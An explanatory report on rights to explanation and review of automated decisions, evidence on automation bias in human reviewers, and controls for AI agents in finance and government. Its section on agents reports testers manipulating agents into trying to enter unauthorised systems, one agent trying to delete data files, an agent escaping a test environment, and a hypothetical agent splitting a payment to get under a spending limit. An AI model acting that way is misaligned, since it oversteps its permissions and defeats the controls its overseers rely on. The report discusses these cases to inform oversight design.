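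The Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It derived this right partly from Article 22(3), reasoning that the rights to give a point of view and contest a decision cannot fully protect people who don't understand the reasons for it. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell someone how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

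Suppose the hiring tool gives 50 per cent of the weight to an applicant's answers, 30 per cent to experience and 20 per cent to continuity of employment. An applicant gets 80, 70 and 20 out of 100, so her total is

0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 65.

The cut-off is 75. If the employer tells her that a continuity score of 70 would have raised her total to 75, she can reply that her year away from work was parental leave. But full marks for her answers would also have raised her total to 75. If the employer told her only that, the explanation would be true but would leave out her best ground for a challenge. The ruling does not specify which change an organisation has to describe. Since the explanation is supposed to help people contest decisions, it should at least cover the factors that lowered their scores most.

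The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that an organisation that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law could not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. By contrast, Colorado's statute lets a deployer withhold a trade secret from its notice if it tells the person it has done so.

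This ruling does not bind British courts either, but the ICO similarly expects organisations to give people information about how they reached a particular decision, including the factors that contributed to it. This information should come with the decision, so that people can judge whether to challenge it.

### What the rejected applicant can obtain

Suppose the applicant with the parental leave is one of the 1,950 people whom the tool rejected without anyone reading their files.

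In the EU, she can get an explanation from the employer, tell a reviewer about her leave, and contest the result. If the employer had no valid exception for automating the rejection, it has broken Article 22, and she can complain to a regulator or seek compensation. In the UK, she can get a similar explanation and review, but neither law entitles her to an interview.

A Colorado employer must tell her within 30 days what role the tool played. She can then ask for her data and correct factual errors, such as wrong dates, but the statute does not require the employer to correct a score or prediction. If the tool had the right dates but treated parental leave as a weakness, she has to rely on human review, and the employer may argue that reviewing many such requests is commercially unreasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and until 2030 must usually give the employer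 60 days to fix a curable violation before going to court.

In California, a business normally doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes that under the state's exception for hiring tools that assess only ability, a business doesn't have to offer either one. She could argue that the exception doesn't cover this tool because parental leave has no bearing on her ability. If the exception does apply, she can find out how the tool processed her information and what it produced, but she has no right to an appeal under these rules.

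In Quebec, a job applicant can learn the main factors behind an automated decision and put her case to someone who can change it. Elsewhere in Canada, the federal directive does not help her against a private employer. In China, she can demand an explanation and refuse a solely automated decision, which gives her a good argument that a person should consider her application. A South Korean employer may have to reprocess her case, but if the decision rests on consent or a contract, she may get only an explanation. In Brazil, the employer has to reconsider the decision, possibly by running the tool again.

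Her chances of getting the job are poor in all these places because none of these laws clearly requires an employer to hold a vacancy open. Review would help her more if she were applying for something that does not run out, such as a welfare benefit, which an agency can backdate.

### Can review replace involvement?

The best argument for relying on review is that it directs human attention to cases where someone has found a problem. If 100 of the 1,950 rejected applicants asked for review and each got half an hour, the reviews would take 50 hours, less than a third of the time needed to give every rejected file five minutes. Those 100 would also get a better hearing, because the reviewer would have their objections and new evidence. The UK's reform is based on much the same reasoning.

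Human review after a decision can miss many errors because few people appeal. Some of the best figures come from American health insurance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports that insurers in Medicare Advantage, private plans mainly for older people, refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023, in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly overturned 81.7 per cent of those. Appeals changed about 306,000 refusals, fewer than one in ten. If only a tenth of the refusals that nobody appealed were also wrong, that would add a further 283,000 wrong refusals. In plans sold through the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, people appealed fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims that year.

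These figures don't measure AI errors, because people made many of the refusals and an insurer may reverse one after the doctor sends a missing document. Patients probably appealed the weakest refusals, so the 81.7 per cent cannot be applied to the rest. Still, the figures show that a low appeal rate is poor evidence that the original decisions were right. Job applicants probably have even less reason to appeal than patients, because the job may be gone and they may want to apply to the same employer again.

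Defenders of human review can reply that organisations make it needlessly hard to request. Colorado's August draft would require organisations to include a labelled link in the notice, keep the number of steps low, and not retaliate against people who ask for a review. These requirements should help people who would appeal if they knew how, but not those who don't know that the tool misread their CV.

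One appeal can help people who never made one. The ICO tells organisations to monitor the results of reviews, because frequent reversals may mean the system has a fault. If a rejected job applicant's review shows that the tool penalises parental leave, the employer could rescore every applicant who took leave. But review rights give a remedy only to the person who asks, so the employer could interview her, leave the other rejections in place, and still have fully honoured her request.

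Canada's directive divides decisions most sensibly. It allows automation with recourse when a decision is easy to reverse and requires a person to decide when it is not. By that standard, hiring is poorly suited to relying only on review after the decision, even though one rejection may do less harm than losing a home. An employer could make such review more suitable by sending applicants their scores and the main reasons for them a week before choosing whom to interview. An applicant could then point out, for example, that she had taken parental leave, while the employer could still offer her an interview.

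## Whether human reviewers catch errors

Human oversight protects people only if the reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one. Researchers have tested this in more than a hundred experiments, with participants including doctors, recruiters and people hired online. Some reviewers cut a system's error rate by more than half, while others raised it.

### When a second look helps

Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and a person reviews every one. The result depends on three rates:

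- **e** is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong;
- **d** is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects;
- **f** is the share of right outputs that the reviewer mistakenly overturns.

The remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

Review therefore reduces errors only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f.

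Suppose the invented hiring tool gets 5 per cent of its decisions wrong, and a recruiter corrects 40 per cent of these errors but also overturns 3 per cent of the right decisions. The final error rate is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.03, or 5.85 per cent, which is worse than having no recruiter. The recruiter introduces more errors than they correct because the tool makes 19 right decisions for every wrong one. If the recruiter overturned only 1 per cent of the right decisions, the final error rate would fall to 3.95 per cent.

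The table shows what happens to 2,000 applications if the recruiter always corrects 40 per cent of the tool's errors.

| Tool's error rate | Right decisions overturned | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 40 of 100 | 57 | 5.85% |
| 5% | 1% | 40 of 100 | 19 | 3.95% |
| 1% | 1% | 8 of 20 | About 20 | 1.59% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 8 of 20 | About 8 | About 1% |

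As a tool becomes more accurate, it is much harder for a reviewer to improve its results. If the tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overturns must be more than 19 times the share of right outputs they overturn. At a 1 per cent error rate, it must be more than 99 times as large, so a recruiter who improved a less accurate tool's results could make a more accurate tool's results worse. A reviewer who overturned the same share of right and wrong outputs would help only if the tool were wrong more than half the time.

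The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is often unrealistic. If each error the recruiter corrected did three times as much harm as each one the recruiter introduced, 40 corrections would prevent more harm than 57 new mistakes would cause. The formula also treats the three rates as independent, although people may check less carefully when a system is usually right. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that the ability to oversee a system decays precisely when the system is good. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at the job site Jobindex, cites evidence of a similar effect in hiring, known as "falling asleep at the wheel".

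### Automation bias among doctors

Automation bias makes human reviewers less likely to catch errors. The formal definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a recruiter overlooks a forged diploma because the tool raised no warning. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a recruiter rejects a good applicant because the tool marked them red.

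Some of the most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can often establish the right answer. For *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn knee ligament in 200 scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart. With the AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. But in 45.5 per cent of their remaining mistakes, a wrong AI diagnosis misled a clinician who read the same scan correctly without it.

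Bauer cites the 45.5 per cent as an example of the automation bias that the AI Act warns about but cannot prevent. But that figure is a share of the few mistakes that remained. The rates in the formula can be calculated from the study's breakdown of all 8,000 assisted readings. The AI was wrong in about 9.1 per cent of readings, and the clinicians gave the right diagnosis in about two thirds of these. When the AI was right, the clinicians were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Together they had an error rate of 3.6 per cent, well below that of either alone, so review worked in this case.

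The conditions were favourable for catching the AI's errors. The task was narrow, the screen showed how reliable each AI diagnosis was likely to be, and the clinicians had seen examples of the AI's mistakes beforehand. Even so, all 20 clinicians whom the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. Asking overseers about their own automation bias is therefore a poor way to find out whether it affects them.

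Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the suggested rating was right and for 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

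At those rates, the inexperienced group would get about 62 per cent of the last 40 mammograms right, compared with 70 per cent if they had accepted every suggestion. Even the very experienced group would get only about 71 per cent right. A real product that was wrong this often might not stay in use for long, but the experiment shows how much a short run of good results can weaken a reviewer's judgement.

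Even trained reviewers can still miss AI errors. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who received advice without errors. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

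*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without an AI assistant. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 consultations with simulated patients. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent of those without it. The study's listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

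The assistant also produced suggestions when the doctors could not see them. When its suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who did not see it. The difference was not statistically significant. Much of the agreement with wrong outputs may therefore come from hard cases that people and machines both get wrong, and a regulator who blamed every missed error on automation bias would overestimate that bias.

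### Better than people alone, but often worse than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems it covered, a person made the final decision after receiving input from an AI, much as a human reviewer does.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by roughly 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by roughly 0.23. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results varied widely between experiments.

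In one of these experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People who were better than the AI at classifying birds improved on its results, while people who were worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews made its results worse. Since the AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, the difference comes entirely from how often people corrected its errors and how often they overrode its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

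Physicians who used a language model gained little of the advantage it had when working alone in a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to the model. Their median score was 76 per cent with access and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

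| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans (Wang and colleagues) | 90.9% | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| Bird images (in Vaccaro and colleagues) | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Fake hotel reviews (in Vaccaro and colleagues) | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Written medical cases (Goh and colleagues) | About 90% | 74% | 76% |

AI systems have improved greatly since these experiments, and they will outperform their reviewers in more and more tasks. Adding a person has usually reduced accuracy in such tasks. The knee scans are an exception, so the loss isn't inevitable.

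The right comparison also depends on the law. If the law already forbids a machine to decide alone, the relevant comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it, and on average the person with AI does better. A government that is considering whether to require a reviewer for an automated system should instead compare the reviewed system with the system alone.

### Recruiters and bank staff

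The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory tool (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game about repaying a loan. They then showed 1,411 human resources and banking professionals 12 pairs of these people as applicants and asked whom they would hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

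Some professionals decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" tool that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told those with a tool which one they had, and warned those with the generic tool that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair tool than the generic one. They had favoured women when deciding without a tool but discriminated against them when using the generic tool, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair tool removed the gender bias but did not reduce the nationality bias.

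The professionals often went against the tools' advice. When a tool's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher than for the other, they chose the better-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the tool, though this may exaggerate its quality, because the researchers had trained it on the same 528 people. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair tool partly to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred.

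This resembles the reviewer in the formula who overturns right and wrong outputs at similar rates. An employer could cite frequent overrides as evidence of careful oversight when its recruiters were replacing the tool's biases with their own. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals also said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

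AI can improve hiring. In two experiments in *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), finalists selected with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists selected from their CVs. This suggests that the AI interviews provided useful information, especially for early-career technical jobs, but it does not show whether anyone would have noticed errors in the AI's reports.

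### Overrides in public services

Experiments cannot show how often officials override a system in their daily work, and field data are scarce. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) proposes surveying people who work with AI in different organisations about how often they override it.

Advisers in Poland's employment offices changed fewer than one in a hundred of the categories an algorithm assigned to jobseekers, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The advisers were under pressure not to make changes, so the low rate is weak evidence that the categories were right.

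Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score when deciding which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate, were better at catching errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Unlike a recruiter who sees only a coloured mark, they could draw on other information about the family.

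### Green's argument against oversight mandates

The best-known case against relying on human reviewers is by Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, who examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. By human oversight, Green means a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. The argument is therefore not aimed at people who monitor a system's results over time. It runs roughly as follows:

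1. Many policies let governments use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. This condition protects people only if the overseers can do what the policies expect of them, such as correcting errors and biases.
3. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore fails to provide the protection that was supposed to justify using the algorithm.
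5. It also does harm, because it makes flawed algorithms seem safe and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.
6. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight as a remedy for the harms of algorithms.

Gaube and colleagues argue that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracy and bias, citing a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen. In the experiment, people recruited online predicted the behaviour of criminal defendants with the help of a risk score. The participants did worse than the score alone, and using it raised their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

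The later evidence supports the claim that people are unreliable overseers, but the fourth step goes too far if it means that they provide no protection. The clinicians reading knee scans caught most of the AI's errors and introduced very few of their own. A rule requiring a reviewer applies equally to people like those clinicians and people like the inexperienced radiologists, so a government cannot know which it has without testing them.

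The claim that mandates do harm is harder to test, but it is consistent with the ICO's finding that many employers wrongly thought their tools only supported decisions. Wilson and colleagues add that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. That gave companies an incentive to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without explaining what the person did.

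### Can better conditions answer the objection?

Better interfaces are one possible reply to Green. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing the likely accuracy of the advice in each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The light was based on ratings from three other language models, so part of the improvement may come from a second automated check. If all the models were prone to the same error, the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis.

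Other designs have been less successful. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average. In one of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is risky because reviewers may stop looking sooner.

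Another option is to hide the AI's advice when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated in a simulation that this would have reduced automation bias by 41.7 per cent, but they did not test it with clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), also a simulation, found that withholding advice helped when the human was better than the AI, but showing all of it worked better when the AI was stronger. A hospital would therefore need to know how its staff compared with the AI before choosing this method.

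More time should help reviewers who currently have too little to read a file. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) ask whether reviewers have enough time and what data and options they receive. None of the trials above varied the time available, so they can't show how many more errors reviewers would catch with an extra five minutes. More time alone would not have helped the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment set aside their own preferences.

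Better incentives may also not be enough. Those professionals departed from the tools' advice even though doing so lost them money. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 hiring study in which reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single score did. Removing a penalty for overrides is still sensible, but it only frees people to use their own judgement, which may be poor.

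Green proposes oversight by institutions instead, which is the most convincing reply. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify its choice in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The justification would then need public review and approval. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy.

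*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment by the Joint Research Centre. It recommends moving from individual oversight to a system that addresses both human and AI biases, with continuous monitoring of outcomes.

Institutional oversight also has limits. An agency that examines an algorithm before using it can discover that it penalises gaps in employment, but not that one applicant's dates are wrong. Someone still has to handle the individual case, and may also owe the applicant a hearing, regardless of how this affects the average error rate. Green does not propose abolishing human oversight, and Green's argument is strongest against accepting it without evidence that it works. A government could address much of this argument by keeping the reviewer and requiring the organisation to show how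 many errors the reviewer catches.

### What regulators could measure

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that regulators can see whether an organisation assigned and trained an overseer but not whether that person can do the job. The usual numbers alone are not enough to judge this.

**Override rates** are the easiest to collect, since most systems can log them. But the override rate, e·d + (1 − e)·f in the formula, counts good and bad overrides together. Take a tool that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. A recruiter who corrects 40 per cent of its errors and overturns 3 per cent of its right decisions has an override rate of 4.85 per cent. So does a recruiter who corrects 97 per cent of its errors and overturns no right decisions. The final error rate is 5.85 per cent with the first recruiter and 0.15 per cent with the second.

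An organisation can separate the two by having someone recheck the overrides without knowing what the tool or the recruiter decided. With 2,000 applications, the first recruiter would make 97 overrides, of which 57 would be mistakes. Rechecking 97 files takes much less work than rechecking 2,000. A sudden change in the override rate is also a useful warning, because the tool, the applicants or the reviewers may have changed.

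**Time per case** can show that careful review was impossible, but not that it took place. The minimum time needed depends on the task. Clinicians with AI help did well with an average of 9.4 seconds per knee scan, which would be far too short for a job application. Logs of which documents the reviewer opened would also help, because *Check the box!*, an experiment on selecting job candidates, found that how intensively people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions.

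Reviewers can check an AI's work and still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents whose work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. Their success at finding defects varied widely across tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same.

**Planted errors** measure d directly, which makes the Global Privacy Assembly's recommendation to use them very valuable. An employer could add invented applicants to the queue, give some of them deliberately wrong scores, and count how many of those scores the recruiters correct. It would have to remove these applicants before choosing whom to interview. A small number of planted errors gives an imprecise estimate. If recruiters corrected 20 out of 50, the estimate would be 40 per cent, but the true rate could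 plausibly be from about 26 to 54 per cent.

Planted errors must also resemble the ones the tool makes. Recruiters will easily notice a score of zero for an excellent CV, but may miss a score that is ten points too low because the tool misinterpreted an accent. Planting many errors could make reviewers more alert than usual, so the tests should be rare enough that reviewers work as they normally would.

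Discrimination is harder to test because there may be no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that an overseer protecting job applicants' rights must consider EU non-discrimination law, which relies more on context and judicial intuition than on a statistical measure chosen by the provider. This makes it difficult to establish that automation bias influenced a particular decision. An employer could instead plant pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality. If recruiters invited more of the men, the employer would have evidence of a problem without deciding who the best candidate was.

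A foreign regulator needs the details of the test to interpret a detection rate. Recruiters who catch 80 per cent of obvious errors may be worse at reviewing than recruiters elsewhere who catch 40 per cent of subtle ones. To compare them, a regulator would need the test cases with planted errors, or at least a description of how the employer made them, along with the tool's own error rate and the share of the tool's correct decisions that the recruiters overturned.

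## Oversight of AI agents that act in many steps

In most experiments on human reviewers, people judged one scan, score or diagnosis at a time. An AI agent's work is harder to divide into separate decisions. To pay one supplier, an agent might open an invoice, find the matching order, correct an address, email a question and transfer the money. It could use four computer systems and finish before anyone has reviewed the first step.

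### Why checking each output stops working

Small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose a task takes 40 actions and the agent gets each one right 99.5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing the task without an error is 0.995^40, or about 82 per cent. Nearly one task in five would contain a mistake, but a reviewer who sampled single actions would find a fault in only about one of every 200. Having a person approve every action is hardly practical. At 50 tasks a day, that would mean 2,000 approvals, which would take about 11 hours at 20 seconds each.

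Agents also act faster than people can respond. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published draft guidance on AI in June 2026. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed". Agents may depart from what a firm intended without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but stopping an agent does not reverse a payment it has already made.

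When several AI components share a task, each may have a different owner. In a response to the FSB's consultation, Ramasamy S argues that information and accountability get lost where one component hands work to the next. Banks tend to validate models and assign responsibility for them one at a time, so nobody is clearly responsible for the handover.

Harm that comes from a sequence of actions is the hardest problem for a reviewer. Suppose an agent updates a supplier's bank details on Monday after receiving an email, then pays a genuine invoice from that supplier on Wednesday. A person who checked the payment would see the right name, amount and order. But if the email came from a thief, the two ordinary actions together have given the thief the money. The same can happen across companies. Stephen T, another respondent, points out that agent activity can look low-risk to each financial institution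 but be high-risk taken together, because no institution sees the whole pattern.

### Triggers, limits, delegation, logs and revocation

Governments and companies are turning to controls that don't depend on someone checking every output. Five of them recur, and each needs an exact meaning:

- **Approval trigger:** a rule, set in advance, that makes an agent wait for a person's approval before it takes a certain kind of action.
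- **Permission limit:** a boundary on the data, tools and actions an agent can use. A spending limit is a permission limit expressed in money.
- **Traceable delegation:** a chain of records that connects each action to the person or organisation the agent acted for and to the authority it had, through every agent that passed on the work.
- **Log:** a record of what the agent did, which data and tools it used, and what happened.
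- **Revocation:** withdrawal of an agent's permissions, so that it can take no further action.

A trigger and a limit can use the same number but work differently. If €1,000 is a trigger, an agent can make a larger payment once somebody approves it, but if it is a limit, the agent cannot make a larger payment at all. The effect of a trigger also depends on what happens when nobody answers the agent's request. If the payment goes ahead after an hour without an answer, the person is only on the loop, because the agent can pay without their approval.

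An approval trigger puts a person in the loop for some of an agent's actions and, at most, on the loop for the rest. "Human in the loop" therefore describes oversight of particular actions, and a company that applies the phrase to a whole agent has not said which actions need a person's approval.

Limits work best when the agent cannot override them. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurance company in which testers could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents were not authorised to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A company could write "never pay more than €1,000" in an agent's instructions, but an agent that misreads or ignores them could still pay more. If the payment system rejects larger transfers, the limit does not depend on the agent following its instructions.

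The Financial Stability Board (FSB)'s June 2026 draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends giving agents and their sub-agents only the minimum permissions they need for their tasks. It also lists what a log may include, such as the agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools it used, and how it interpreted success. Ramasamy S wanted the FSB to distinguish a rationale that an AI system generates from an explanation that someone has verified. The distinction matters in an investigation because an agent's stated reason for paying an invoice is another output that may be wrong, so the record of which account received the money is better evidence.

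*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes recording each handoff between agents as a separate entry, so that delegation can be traced. Without these entries, a company might know that an agent made a payment but not which other agent asked for it. The company also needs these records to revoke authority. If an agent has passed part of its authority to three sub-agents, withdrawing only that agent's permissions may leave the sub-agents running.

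### What financial authorities recommend

In May 2026, Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board had questioned the value of a human in the loop and suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. Nassr and Mueller (2026) write in *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* that many struggle to explain how a human in the loop should work in practice, and that the growing volume and speed of transactions make human oversight harder.

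The FSB still kept human approval in its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. The FSB said it had strengthened its recommendations because of feedback on the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks. Policymakers had also become more worried after several incidents, including one in which an agent escaped a test environment.

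This is compatible with the officials' doubts if approval covers only selected actions and someone remains accountable for the rest. The June draft gives examples of actions that could need approval: high-risk actions, steps outside the agent's original scope, and transactions above a certain value. It suggests having one or two people approve transactions, especially those involving customers' money. It also suggests keeping agents out of payment systems, so that a person has to make each payment.

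The FSB's practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. This is reasonable because a sum that is trivial to a large bank could ruin a small broker. But two banks could truthfully say that they use risk-based triggers even if one asks for approval at €500 and the other at €5 million. A foreign supervisor would need to know the amount, whether it applies to each payment or to a running total, and what happens if nobody responds.

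The FSB's draft suggested that firms adapt human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text drops this and instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible. An employee who may spend up to €1,000 without approval will normally understand that splitting a €9,500 payment into ten parts is cheating, but an agent told to pay suppliers quickly may do it because its instructions don't rule it out.

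### Singapore's four levels

In January 2026, Singapore launched a guide for businesses on governing agentic AI, written by its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA released a revised version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Its recommendations are not legally binding.

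IMDA distinguishes an agent's *action-space* from its *autonomy*. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how much the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. An agent that plans its own research but can only read files has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space, while one that follows a fixed procedure for transferring millions has little autonomy and a large action-space.

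IMDA then describes four levels of human involvement, which the table compares with the forms of oversight in the FSB's June draft. The matches are approximate because neither body designed its categories to fit the other's.

| Singapore's level | What the person does | Closest form in the FSB draft |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | Human-in-the-loop |
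| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as making a payment, and can take over at any time | Between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or deals with failures, such as a payment above a set amount | Human-on-the-loop, with approval triggers |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing during the task, but may audit the actions later | Human-in-command, if someone sets the agent's limits and manages its overall effects |

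The names could mislead an official abroad. "Agent operates, human approves" sounds as if a person approves everything, but it involves fewer approvals than "agent and human collaborate". A Singaporean company and a foreign supervisor could both use the word "approves" without realizing that they mean different actions.

IMDA considers it impractical at scale to oversee all agents' work continuously. It recommends checkpoints for significant actions, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones, and regular audits of whether the people at those checkpoints are still effective. It regards automation bias as a bigger concern as agents become more capable, and recommends monitoring how often people override agents and how quickly they respond. The Financial Stability Board suggests investigating when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. A high approval rate can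 also mean that the agent is good, so it is only a reason to look closer. Very short response times would strengthen the suspicion that people are approving recommendations without checking them.

### Estonia's identity codes for agents

A company's internal triggers and limits give little help to outsiders who deal with its agents. A bank or public authority that receives a request from an agent needs to know whom the agent represents and what the agent is allowed to do. At the United Nations session in July, Costa Rica's minister argued that interoperability for agents must include verifiable identity, traceable delegation, machine-readable permissions, secure data exchange, auditable actions, and effective revocation. The minister cited Estonia's Aruait project as an example.

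Estonia is also planning official identities for agents, an idea Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved in June. According to bne IntelliNews' *Estonia plans world's first digital identities for AI agents* (2026), Michal wants it to be clear who acts for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) says people should be able to limit an agent to, for example, viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or acting within a financial limit. Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ID codes to govern autonomous agents* (2026) reports that the plan also aims to ensure nobody has to give an AI assistant access to all their rights, services and data.

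Aruait is a project to test some of these ideas in public services. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a page from RIA, the state's information system authority, lists a budget of €1 million and a two-year term ending in April 2028. The project will test permission checks and evidence of agents' actions in one complete service, and establish where a person must intervene, approve or sign. The results are not available yet, but they should help governments decide where to require human approval.

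The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that rules for agents are unreliable unless people can identify and trace the agents. Giving agents identity codes is worthwhile because it makes it easier to find who is responsible, but a code cannot show that an action was right, since a properly registered agent can still pay the wrong supplier. DigiconAsia notes that Estonia has not decided how authorities will deal with agents that exceed their permissions, or who will be liable in disputes.

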